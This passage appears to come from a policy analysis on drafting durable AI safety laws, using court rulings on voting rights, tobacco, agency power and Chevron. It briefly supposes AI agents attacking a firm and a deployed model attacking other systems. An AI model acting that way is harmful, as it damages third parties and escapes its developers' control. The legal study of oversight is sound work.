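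Justice Alito, writing for the Supreme Court majority, began with the phrase "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". In the majority's view, any voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else lives in the district, which depends on the criteria the state used to draw it. A Republican in a mostly Democratic district, for example, also has a poor chance. The majority therefore read Section 2 as entitling minority voters to whatever chance the state's lawful criteria produce, and to "nothing less and nothing more".

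The majority argued that the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress was enforcing, forbids only intentional discrimination. In its view, Congress may enforce that right but may not change its content, so a ban on unequal results alone would exceed Congress's power. The majority chose the reading that avoided this problem. Alito added that *White*, the source of the 1982 wording, had involved strong circumstantial evidence of a racial purpose. He also argued that reading section 2 to require a certain number of minority districts would conflict with the proviso.

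The majority also thought the *Gingles* test was out of date. Southern states now have two competitive parties, and race often correlates with party. Since 2019, federal courts have refused to hear complaints that a map unfairly favours one party, which gives the losing party a reason to present its complaint as one about race. Modern software can generate thousands of alternative maps, so the majority reasoned that plaintiffs with a good case should be able to find one that meets all the state's lawful goals.

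Plaintiffs must now do much more at each step. They must draw their example maps without using race, and those maps must serve the state's political aims, including protecting incumbents, just as well as the state's own map does. They must also show that racial voting patterns remain after accounting for party. Evidence of past discrimination counts for much less than evidence of intentional discrimination today.

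Kagan's dissent argues that this brings back the rule Congress rejected in 1982. She imagines a legislature splitting a compact, mostly Black district into six pieces and attaching each to a mostly white district. If Black voters there favour Democrats and white voters favour Republicans, the state can say it acted for party advantage, and the challenge will fail. She reads *White* as a decision about effects, because the Court had considered facts that were neither improper nor invidious. She also quotes Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the *Callais* majority, as writing in 2023 that section 2 "establishes an effects test, not an intent test".

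The majority denies that it has restored *Bolden*, because a plaintiff need only prove circumstances that support a "strong inference" of intent, not intent itself. That difference could decide a case in which a state has no plausible explanation for its map. But a plaintiff who proves only an unequal result now loses, even though the House had set out to help such plaintiffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), a neutral briefing for legislators, describes the decision as having "significantly narrowed" these challenges.

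Courts applied the ruling to finished cases within months. Rice reports in *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia* that a federal appeals court in August sent back a case that Black voters had won in 2023. Hutzler (2026) reports in *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding* that the Supreme Court returned two Washington State cases to a lower court in October.

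Another override would be harder than in 1982 because the majority tied its reading to the limits of Congress's power. Ayanna Pressley renewed her call for a new voting rights bill on the day of the decision, in *Pressley Rips SCOTUS Decision Gutting Voting Rights Act* (2026), but a bill that only repeated the results test in clearer words would probably fail. The Congressional Research Service suggests race-neutral standards for maps, such as independent commissions, or further bans on intentional discrimination. States can also act, and Wang (2026), in *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights*, counts state voting rights acts among the few protections left.

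A court could likewise read an AI reporting duty narrowly to avoid the compelled-speech objection that xAI has raised. Clearer wording might then not be enough to restore the duty.

### The four repairs compared

| | Years from ruling to repair | Years from repair to cutback | Main drafting features | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 1.9 | 12 in a trial court; 36 in the Supreme Court (*Young*, partial) | Expanded definition with "not limited to"; separate equal-treatment clause | A separate duty to accommodate, added in 2022, does much of the work |
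| Proof of motive | 2.6 | 5 in an appeals court; 18 in the Supreme Court (*Gross*) | Precise new test for one kind of claim; silent on related provisions | Holds for the claims it names; lost for age and retaliation |
| Disability | 9.3 after *Sutton*; 6.7 after *Toyota* | Scattered errors in lower courts; none in the Supreme Court after 18 | Named the rejected rulings; rule of construction; detailed provisions; agency authority | Definition intact; disputes have moved to other terms |
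| Voting | 2.2 | 12 for a minor limit (*Holder*); 39 (*Brnovich*); 44 (*Callais*) | General standard borrowed from an earlier case; limiting proviso; rejection of *Bolden* only in a committee report | Much weaker, with constitutional limits on a new repair |

Three of the repairs came within three years, which is typical of restorative overrides. The repair of the disability law took nine years and was the most thorough of the four. The delay may have helped, since by 2008 disability groups could point to years of lost cases and both sides knew which sentences had caused the trouble. But courts applied the narrow reading to workers throughout those nine years.

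In the employment cases, plaintiffs' setbacks mostly involved issues just beyond what Congress had spelled out. Courts accepted that pregnancy was covered but rejected claims about breastfeeding, applied the motivating-factor test to sex but not to age, and took a broader view of who was disabled but a stricter view of who was qualified. This matches the exception reading described in the previous section and suggests splitting H into two numbers. The chance that courts obey a repair on the facts of the original case looks high, perhaps 0.8 or 0.9. The chance that they extend it to the next set of facts is much lower, and new facts will arise constantly under a duty on a technology that changes every few months.

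The voting history doesn't fit that pattern, because there the Court reinterpreted the central words. The 1982 text made this easier because it defined a violation by the totality of circumstances, which leaves judges to decide which circumstances count, and borrowed its key phrase from a decision that both sides could later cite in their favour. The majority in *Callais* criticised *Gingles* for moving straight from the statute to the Senate committee's report. Judges who share that view will give little weight to a rejection of the old ruling that appears only in such a report, whereas the 2008 disability law put its rejection in the statute itself.

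The Supreme Court did not cut back the core of any of the four repairs within ten years of its enactment, and it read three of them generously during their first twelve years. This is somewhat reassuring for a drafter planning ten years ahead, but lower courts were less reliable over the same period.

### What four chosen cases cannot prove

These histories can't be used to estimate R, the chance of repair, because Congress repaired the statute in all four. The selection deliberately excludes rulings that Congress left alone, such as *Vance*. It also misses overrides that courts simply followed, such as tax amendments, because people rarely write 40-year histories of them. These four famous disputes therefore probably make re-narrowing look more common than it is.

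The clean record over the first ten years is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each repair had an even chance of losing its core in the Supreme Court within ten years, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four did. That figure assumes the outcomes were independent, but the same Court, and often the same justices, decided the cases, so the chance is probably higher.

It is hard to tell how much of the disability law's success came from its findings and its rule of construction, because the law differs from the others in several ways at once. Employers had agreed to the text, both parties supported it, and it raised no constitutional question about race. It is also the youngest of the four. In 2000, when the voting amendment was as old as the disability amendment is now, it too had lost little in the Supreme Court. And the detailed provisions on medication and intermittent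 conditions may account for most of the disability law's success, in which case a drafter who copied only the rule of construction would not get the same result.

All four statutes also concern civil rights, where Barnes found judges unusually divided after overrides, so these statutes may be a poor guide to AI duties. A fair test of any one drafting feature would compare overrides with and without it in a single field, following both groups for the same number of years.

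## Choosing what goes in the statute, in a regulation or in a technical standard

A legislature that wants AI developers to protect their models from theft can write the security measures into the statute, tell an agency to set them by regulation, or require developers to follow a technical standard, a document setting out a method that specialists have agreed on. It can also leave the matter to the companies' own promises. The choice affects who can change the requirements later and who can challenge them in court.

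| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | Who can challenge it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, normally with the president's or governor's signature | Often years; weeks if a suitable bill is already moving | Anyone it burdens, on constitutional grounds; a defendant can also dispute its meaning | The text goes out of date and nobody repairs it |
| Regulation | The agency, within its statutory powers | One to several years | Anyone it injures | A court finds that the agency lacked authority, or a new administration withdraws it |
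| Technical standard | The body that wrote it | Months for agency guidance; about three years for an international standard | Mostly people who challenge the law that adopts it | The law keeps pointing to an old edition |
| Voluntary commitment | The companies | At once | Almost nobody | Companies ignore it or drop it |

Estimates of how long each kind of rule takes to make are rough. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 federal regulations in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average.

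### Regulations stay open to new lawsuits

In 2011 the Federal Reserve Board limited the fee that large banks may collect on a debit card purchase to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price. Retail groups sued, arguing that the limit was higher than the statute allowed, but in 2014 an appeals court accepted the Board's reading of the statute as reasonable. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and joined a new suit against the same rule in 2021. Most suits against the federal government must begin within six years after the right to sue "first accrues", and the lower courts held that the six years had started in 2011.

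In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the time limit for suing over a regulation starts for each plaintiff when the regulation injures them, because nobody can sue before then. Justice Jackson objected that agencies "can be sued in perpetuity over every final decision they make". The majority replied that companies could always dispute a rule's legality once an agency enforced it against them, and that later courts could often rely on earlier rulings upholding the rule.

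The debit card rule survived its first big lawsuit in 2014 but later lost to a business that did not exist when the Board issued the rule. The Supreme Court had ended *Chevron* deference three days before it decided *Corner Post*, and a district judge then read the statute afresh. Cooley's *District Court Vacates Regulation II's Debit Card Interchange Fee Standard* (2025) reports that the judge struck down the entire regulation but left it in force during the appeal. The Board lost again in October 2026, 15 years after it issued the regulation, according to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026).

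New AI companies appear every month, so there will always be new plaintiffs who can challenge an AI regulation. The ruling can also help people harmed by a weak regulation. Corner Post itself wanted a stricter cap, and a firm attacked by a developer's AI agents in 2035 might use the ruling to challenge a lax security rule from 2028.

Congress can close much of this gap in the statute that authorises the regulation. The six-year limit is a default that Congress can replace. The Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024) cites the Clean Water Act, under which some challenges must begin within 120 days of the agency's action. An AI statute should likewise set a deadline that runs from the date of publication, and avoid the word "accrues". Even then, a developer facing a penalty could probably still argue that the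 regulation misreads the statute. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court let defendants do this unless Congress has expressly ruled it out. Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2024 to reverse *Corner Post* for all agencies, but neither passed.

### What a new administration can undo

In 2023 President Biden ordered AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). A regulation proposed under the order also disappeared. It would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety evaluations and how they protected their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate that the burden amounted to about five companies each sending one email every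 few months, and add that the companies had not objected to the basic idea.

An administration has to work harder to remove a final regulation. It must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and courts can reject bad reasons. The Supreme Court did so in 1983, after the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. Under the Congressional Review Act, however, both houses of Congress can cancel a recent regulation by simple majority if the president agrees, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. A regulation finished in the last months of a presidency is especially easy to cancel this way.

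Suppose, with made-up values, that the other party takes over the presidency at half of all inaugurations and withdraws the regulation 40% of the time when it does. The regulation then has a 20% chance of ending at each inauguration and a 36% chance of ending at one of the next two. Even with no risk from the courts, it would survive with probability 0.64, almost the same as the 0.636 estimated earlier for a federal statute that courts might narrow. The comparison slightly favours the statute because it leaves out the chance of repeal. But it suggests that moving a duty from statute to regulation can reduce its durability as much as all the court risk does.

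### How statutes go out of date

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital music recorders to include a system that limited copying. Winter and Bullock cite it as a law that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Congress had written the Act's definitions around devices that made copies directly from recordings. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, partly because the Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive.

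The same thing could happen to an AI statute that lists particular attacks, tests or hardware. Even a court that was not hostile to the duty could read it narrowly, because the words would not cover new products. The chance that Congress would fix the statute within five years is perhaps 10%, so an obsolete list could stay in force for most of the statute's useful life.

This is why agencies and safety advocates sometimes look for an older, broader statute instead of waiting for a new one. The Biden reporting proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and some conservatives objected to that legal basis. The administration dropped the proposal before any court ruled on the objection, but an earlier dispute over cigarettes shows how such a case can turn out.

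### How the FDA lost and regained power over tobacco

The federal food and drug statute of 1938 covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that this did not include cigarettes unless their makers advertised a health benefit. It reversed its position in 1996, after obtaining evidence that manufacturers knew how nicotine affected smokers and designed their products accordingly. It concluded that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and issued a regulation that banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted vending machines, billboards near schools and other advertising that reached children.

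Tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). Justice O'Connor's majority opinion relied on the rest of the 1938 statute, which requires the FDA to keep unsafe devices off the market. The agency had found that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so the majority reasoned that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes if they were devices. Yet since 1965 Congress had passed six laws that regulated tobacco and assumed it would stay on sale, and it had passed them while the FDA was denying that it had any power over cigarettes. The majority doubted that Congress would have delegated a decision of such economic and political importance so indirectly.

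Justice Breyer argued in dissent that nicotine plainly fits the words of the statute and that the FDA could choose a milder remedy than a ban, since a sudden ban might harm addicted smokers. His reading of the definition is arguably more natural on its own, but the majority better explained how the definition fitted with everything Congress had done since. *Chevron* was still in force in 2000, so the agency lost under rules more favourable to agencies than today's. Courts later built the major questions doctrine partly on this decision, requiring Congress to speak clearly before an agency may claim power of great economic or political significance.

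The override took more than nine years. In 2004 the Senate voted to give the FDA the power it wanted, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the provision from the final bill. The House passed a version in 2008, but it did not become law. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act became law in June 2009, with support from Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company. It gave the FDA express authority over tobacco and required it to reissue most of the 1996 regulation. The Act also barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright, to settle the problem that had troubled the majority in 2000.

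Courts have left that basic authority in place for 17 years, but several of the powers that the Act left to regulation have been much less reliable:

- The Act applied to cigarettes at once and let the FDA add other tobacco products by regulation. The agency used this power to cover e-cigarettes in 2016, seven years after the Act. Some sellers then switched to nicotine made in a laboratory, which fell outside the definition because it did not come from tobacco, and Congress had to amend the statute in 2022.
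- Congress told the FDA to require picture warnings on cigarette packs. A court struck down the first regulation in 2012 on free-speech grounds. The FDA issued another in 2020, and in January 2025 a judge in Texas postponed it on the ground that the agency had probably departed from the statute.
- The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

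The closest equivalent of the FDA's 1996 tobacco regulation would be an AI safety agency's order blocking a model's release under a statute written for something else. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for AI models. The tobacco case supports that conclusion, and it also suggests that a failed attempt can leave the agency with no authority over the product for years. This warning applies less to a state attorney general who sues under a general law on nuisance or unfair competition, since enforcing such laws is already part of the job.

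### Technical standards

Technical standards suit matters on which good practice changes quickly. For many years, security rules required people to change their passwords every few months. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised against this because people respond by choosing weak passwords. NIST could correct its guidance by publishing a new edition, whereas a legislature that had put the password rule in a statute would have had to amend the statute.

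When a law makes a technical standard compulsory, federal agencies generally have to adopt a specific edition, so the legal duty stays the same when the standards body publishes a better one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted limits on hundreds of chemicals in 1971, many of them from a list that specialists had drawn up in 1968. In 1989 it tried to update them all together. A court rejected the update in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately, and most of the old limits still apply.

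Standards can also arrive late. In the European Union, companies that follow certain official standards may presume they comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The Commission asked for those standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline, which was one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. A statute should therefore state what a developer must do if no standard exists yet.

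Companies have the most relevant expertise and often the most seats on the committees that write standards. In the United States, a law that let a private committee make the final decision on a binding duty would also be open to constitutional challenge. An agency can reduce both problems by deciding whether to adopt each standard and publishing its reasons.

### The White House accord as a voluntary commitment

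On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The signatories accepted that legislators might later turn these measures into law.

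The accord moved much faster than legislation could. Within ten weeks the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold a meeting of the board committees by 31 January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

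In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Courts can't narrow an accord that creates no legal duty, but they also can't order a company to keep it. The public may not know what companies have agreed to. The administration also runs a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and in September a coalition of advocates asked it to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

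Voluntary commitments still help a drafter in two ways. A company that publicly claims to follow the accord but doesn't may be deceiving its customers or investors, which existing laws forbid. A practice is also easier to make compulsory once all the leading companies have adopted it. Winter and Bullock note that California's and New York's laws mostly require the kinds of documents that developers were already producing.

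### Choosing the enforcer

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits federal agencies' power to impose fines themselves, which looks like the quickest way to enforce a rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. Six Supreme Court justices held that this violated his constitutional right to a jury, mainly because the fine served to punish him, but also because the charge closely resembled fraud, which juries have tried for centuries. The dissenting justices counted more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties and that the ruling might threaten.

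Two years later the Court upheld a different arrangement by eight votes to one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued penalties of $12 million to $80 million against four mobile phone carriers over the sale of customers' location data. The justices found no violation because a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and proves the case to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes the features a drafter could copy: the agency may investigate and announce a penalty, but the trial must start afresh, no interest may build up in the meantime, and the agency may not hold the unpaid penalty against the company elsewhere.

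A fine for lying in a safety framework looks much like a fine for fraud, while a fine for a late incident report has no obvious precursor in the common law. But since the Court gave most weight to the remedy, it is safer to provide a jury trial for both. The agency would then depend on the Justice Department, which may decline to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could avoid this by letting the agency bring its own cases in court. State agencies have more freedom because the federal right to a civil jury does not bind the states, although state constitutions have similar rights.

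Attorneys general avoid the *Jarkesy* problem by suing in an ordinary court. A single attorney general can still lose interest or be voted out, which is the main weakness of enforcement under California's SB 53. Under the Great American AI Act, federal and state attorneys general would share enforcement. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, explains that this keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". If three enforcers each had an even chance of ignoring a violation, and decided independently, all three would ignore it only one time in eight. The real benefit is smaller because attorneys general of the same party tend to make similar decisions. Having more than one enforcer helped with tobacco. In 1998, while the FDA's regulation was held up in court, 46 states settled their claims against the largest cigarette companies on terms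 that banned most billboards and cartoon advertising.

Private lawsuits would add many more enforcers, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury (the standing requirement). In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for this, because the agency had not sent the others' files to any business. Someone who only fears an unreported AI incident would have a weaker claim than the excluded plaintiffs. A statutory right to information can sometimes support a suit, as it did for voters seeking campaign finance records in *FEC v. Akins* (1998).

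State courts apply their own standing rules, which can be looser than the federal rules. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed people to sue over the unlawful collection of fingerprints and face scans without showing any further harm. A 2023 ruling exposed one restaurant chain to damages that the chain estimated at more than $17 billion, and in 2024 the legislature reduced the damages available. Private suits also put a duty before many more judges, which raises N, the chance that one of them narrows it. Such suits fit best where the victim is obvious, such as an employee whom a developer has dismissed for reporting a danger.

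### The case for keeping AI rules easy to revise

Making a rule durable is worthwhile only if the rule is good, and nobody yet knows which AI rules will turn out to be good. Winter and Bullock base their strategy of "radical optionality" on this uncertainty. They think AI might transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, but that nobody can predict which dangers it will bring. They therefore argue that government should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well later, since it will need years to recruit experts and learn how to handle sensitive information.

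Winter and Bullock would write rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, or rules that require a company to reduce a risk but let it choose the method. They would also let an agency define "frontier model" and keep the definition current. Their main example is California's vetoed SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it is so far below $100 million that the threshold would probably still have missed the model. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the threshold served a political purpose by assuring small companies that the law would not reach them, and that voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures.

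Their argument is strong for technical details but weaker for the duty itself, because an agency that can raise a threshold to keep pace with technology can also raise it until nobody is covered. The reporting rule in their essay was abandoned because a new president disagreed with the old one, not because of new evidence about AI. Agencies also don't always update rules quickly, as the workplace chemical limits and the seven-year wait to regulate e-cigarettes show.

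Congress has used two devices that keep some flexibility without leaving everything to the agency. The first is a default rule that applies if the agency fails to act. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and banned burying the waste automatically if the agency missed its deadlines. An AI statute could similarly contain a simple security duty that applies until the agency issues a better one. The second device lets an agency tighten a standard but not weaken it, as federal energy law does for the Energy Department's appliance efficiency standards. In 2004 an appeals court used that provision to stop the department from relaxing a standard for air conditioners.

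A one-way rule can lock in a mistake, which is what Winter and Bullock fear. Such a rule is easier to justify for reporting and publication, which cost developers little and supply information that later rules will need, than for a particular test that researchers may discredit next year. The two aims are mostly compatible for these reporting and publication duties, since Winter and Bullock want governments to start collecting information now.

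### Where the five duties belong

The statute should contain the duty to publish a safety framework, the list of subjects the framework must cover, and the obligation to follow it, because these will go out of date slowly. An agency can set the level of detail by regulation, and technical standards can supply methods of risk assessment.

For incident reporting, the statute should state the duty, the deadline and the main kinds of incident, including incidents during internal testing. A regulation can add new kinds. If the statute left the whole list to the agency, a later administration could empty it.

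The statute should require developers to secure model weights against theft, but it should not list specific security measures, because attackers will probably make today's measures obsolete before Congress responds. A regulation can specify how capable an attacker each class of model must withstand, and technical standards can cover access controls and hardware.

**Outside audits** need statutory rules on the auditor's independence and access, because companies have most reason to resist these. Audit methods belong in technical standards because they are still developing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a workable arrangement, in which a federal centre licenses auditors and may revoke a licence for obsolete methods. The draft it summarises would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they audited, which would remove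 one reason for them to be careful.

The power to stop a dangerous deployment needs the clearest statutory basis because of the tobacco ruling. Mark and Scher also expect developers to argue that blocking a release restrains speech in advance, but they think an approval system with proper procedural safeguards would probably survive. The Clean Air Act is a possible model for emergencies. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency order a polluter to stop at once, but the order lapses after 60 days unless the agency goes to court. The Great American AI Act would only let attorneys general ask a judge for an injunction, which is legally safer but may be too slow to stop a model that is already attacking other systems.

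| Duty | Statute | Regulation | Technical standard | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Duty to publish and follow it; required subjects | Level of detail; rules on redaction | Methods of risk assessment | Federal and state attorneys general |
| Report incidents | Duty, deadline, core list of incidents | Additional incidents; reporting form | Severity scales | Agency penalty with a jury trial; attorneys general as a backup |
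| Secure model weights | Duty to prevent theft; a basic requirement until the agency acts | Protection level for each class of model | Specific security measures | Agency, through inspections and court orders |
| Submit to outside audit | Duty, independence, access to records | Licensing of auditors | Audit methods | Agency for auditors; attorneys general for developers |
| Stop a dangerous deployment | Power to stop, legal test, time limit, court review | Procedure for emergency orders | Tests that supply evidence of danger | Agency for a short emergency order; a court for anything longer |

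## Giving an agency power that courts will respect

Under this division, an agency would decide which extra incidents developers must report, how capable an attacker their security must withstand and who may audit them. Its regulations will bind developers only if judges accept that the statute gave it the authority to make those decisions. Until 2024, an agency could often win that argument by showing that the statute was unclear. It now has to show that Congress gave it the choice. That depends largely on the *delegation clause*, the words that give an agency power to make rules, define terms or exercise judgement.

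### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

The Clean Air Act regulates each "stationary source" of pollution. In the early 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole factory as one source, as though it stood under a bubble, so a company could add a polluting machine if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld this policy with a test in two steps:

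1. The judge used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the judge applied that answer.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen.

The agency won at the second step even if it had changed its interpretation over the years. The justices later explained the rule as a presumption that Congress wants the agency that administers a statute to resolve its ambiguities.

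Six justices rejected that presumption in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether herring boats had to pay for the observers who monitored their catch. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that many ambiguities are accidental, so an unclear word isn't evidence that Congress wanted an agency to choose its meaning. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, and courts may not accept any other.

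Roberts also complained that *Chevron* let agencies change course without permission from Congress. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, looked at two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies seldom reversed the legal readings behind them. This weakens the complaint about instability but doesn't address the argument from the 1946 Act.

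Rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents. That helps the EPA, which won many such cases, but a new AI agency would start with no rulings of its own.

### Delegations that judges still honour

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice. Roberts listed three ways in which Congress does this.

| What Congress gives the agency | Example | Possible use in an AI statute |
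|---|---|---|
| Power to define a term | The Labor Secretary defines "companionship services" for an exemption from wage law | The meaning of "deployed" or "frontier model" |
| Power to fill in the details of a scheme | An 1825 ruling supplied the phrase "fill up the details" | Contents and form of a safety framework |
| Power to act under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" | The EPA regulates certain power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary" | The level of security that model weights need |

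Another of his examples of a power to define terms resembles a duty to report AI incidents. Nuclear companies must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". Because Congress told the Commission to define the phrase, the Commission does not have to persuade a judge that it is ambiguous.

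The judge still decides how far the delegation reaches and whether the agency gave good reasons. An agency with power to define "deployed" could not define it to include a model that nobody has trained. Even a flexible word such as "appropriate" has limits. Roberts cited *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) to show that the word leaves room for judgement, but the EPA lost that case because five justices thought it unreasonable to call a regulation of power plants appropriate without considering the cost.

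Nearly every regulatory statute lets the agency issue rules to carry it out. A speaker quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* warned that such a general grant will not by itself earn deference from the courts, but that a grant that includes some discretion can.

### Expertise and findings of fact

An agency without a delegation can still try to persuade the court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which *Loper Bright* left in place, judges give an agency's reading as much weight as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency deserve. The reading carries more weight if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An AI safety agency should therefore publish its reading of the main terms in its first year, before a dispute arises.

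Political control may reduce that weight. Schmitt's *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report* (2025) notes that a February 2025 executive order requires every federal agency to align its legal interpretations with guidance from the President and the Attorney General. A developer could then argue that an agency's reading of "deployed" came from the White House rather than from engineers. Federal appeals courts also disagree about how much respect *Skidmore* calls for, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025).

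Agencies are in a stronger position on facts and policy. The 1946 Act requires courts to respect findings of fact supported by enough evidence, and to reject policy choices only if they are arbitrary. A drafter can use this by making a duty depend on whether a model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen, which is mostly a question of fact, rather than on whether the model is "deployed", which is a question of law. A judge will hesitate to overrule an agency that has run the tests.

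### How often agencies win in court

Several studies have measured how often federal courts accept an agency's reading. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) reports three earlier ones. Schuck and Elliott compared selected years before and after *Chevron*, Barnett and Walker covered appeals courts from 2003 to 2013, and Eskridge and Baer covered the Supreme Court. Stiglitz also used language models, trained on experts' annotations, to search about 500,000 published federal decisions going back to 1875. The main count for the period since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* comes from *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026).

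| Study | Cases | Share that agencies won |
|---|---|---|
| Schuck and Elliott | Appeals courts, selected years | 55% in 1965, 61% in 1975, 76% in 1984, 81% in 1985, 76% in 1988 |
| Eskridge and Baer | Supreme Court, 1984–2006 | 69% |
| Barnett and Walker | Appeals courts, 2003–2013 | 71% overall; 77% under *Chevron*, 56% under *Skidmore* |
| Stiglitz | Appeals courts since 1875 | About 60%, both before and after *Chevron* |
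| Goodwin and Holm | 91 lower-court cases in the 14 months after *Loper Bright* | 57% |

The 21-point gap in Barnett and Walker's figures may overstate how much *Chevron* helped agencies, because judges had some choice about when to apply it and may have preferred it when they already agreed with the agency. Stiglitz tried to avoid this problem by comparing agencies' win rates before and after 1984, using periods of five to forty years on each side and, in some tests, the same judges. In the appeals courts, nearly every estimate of *Chevron*'s effect was indistinguishable from zero, and all but one were precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points.

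Agencies may have adopted bolder readings once they expected deference, which would hide a real effect. *Chevron* also applied to every federal court at once, so there is no unaffected group of courts for comparison. Stiglitz's own explanation is that judges usually accept the agency's view because they have too little time to examine every regulation afresh, but in the few cases they care about, they can interpret any doctrine to reach the result they want. A fight over halting a leading AI model would surely be one of those cases.

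Goodwin and Holm sorted their cases by how the court resolved them, which is more useful to a drafter than the overall rate.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* controlled | 5 | 5 |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |

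Respect for expertise made little difference in the last group. Agencies won 8 of the 15 cases (53%) in which the court considered the *Skidmore* factors, and 19 of the other 34 (56%).

The 89% win rate should be read with caution. It comes from only 18 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 97%. A judge who finds that Congress gave the agency discretion has nearly decided the case in the agency's favor, so whether a case counts among the 18 depends partly on whether the agency won. A "win" here also means only that the court accepted the agency's reading, and courts still struck down some of the regulations for other reasons.

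Interested parties interpret the same period differently. Goodwin and Holm's organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform, favours regulation and sees a marked decline from the *Chevron* years. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), welcomes that decline as a sign that judges are doing their job. A Justice Department lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters calls the win rates "pretty consistent", and Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reports a similar view from the department. They disagree partly about the baseline, because 57% is well below Barnett and Walker's 71% but close to Stiglitz's long-run 60%.

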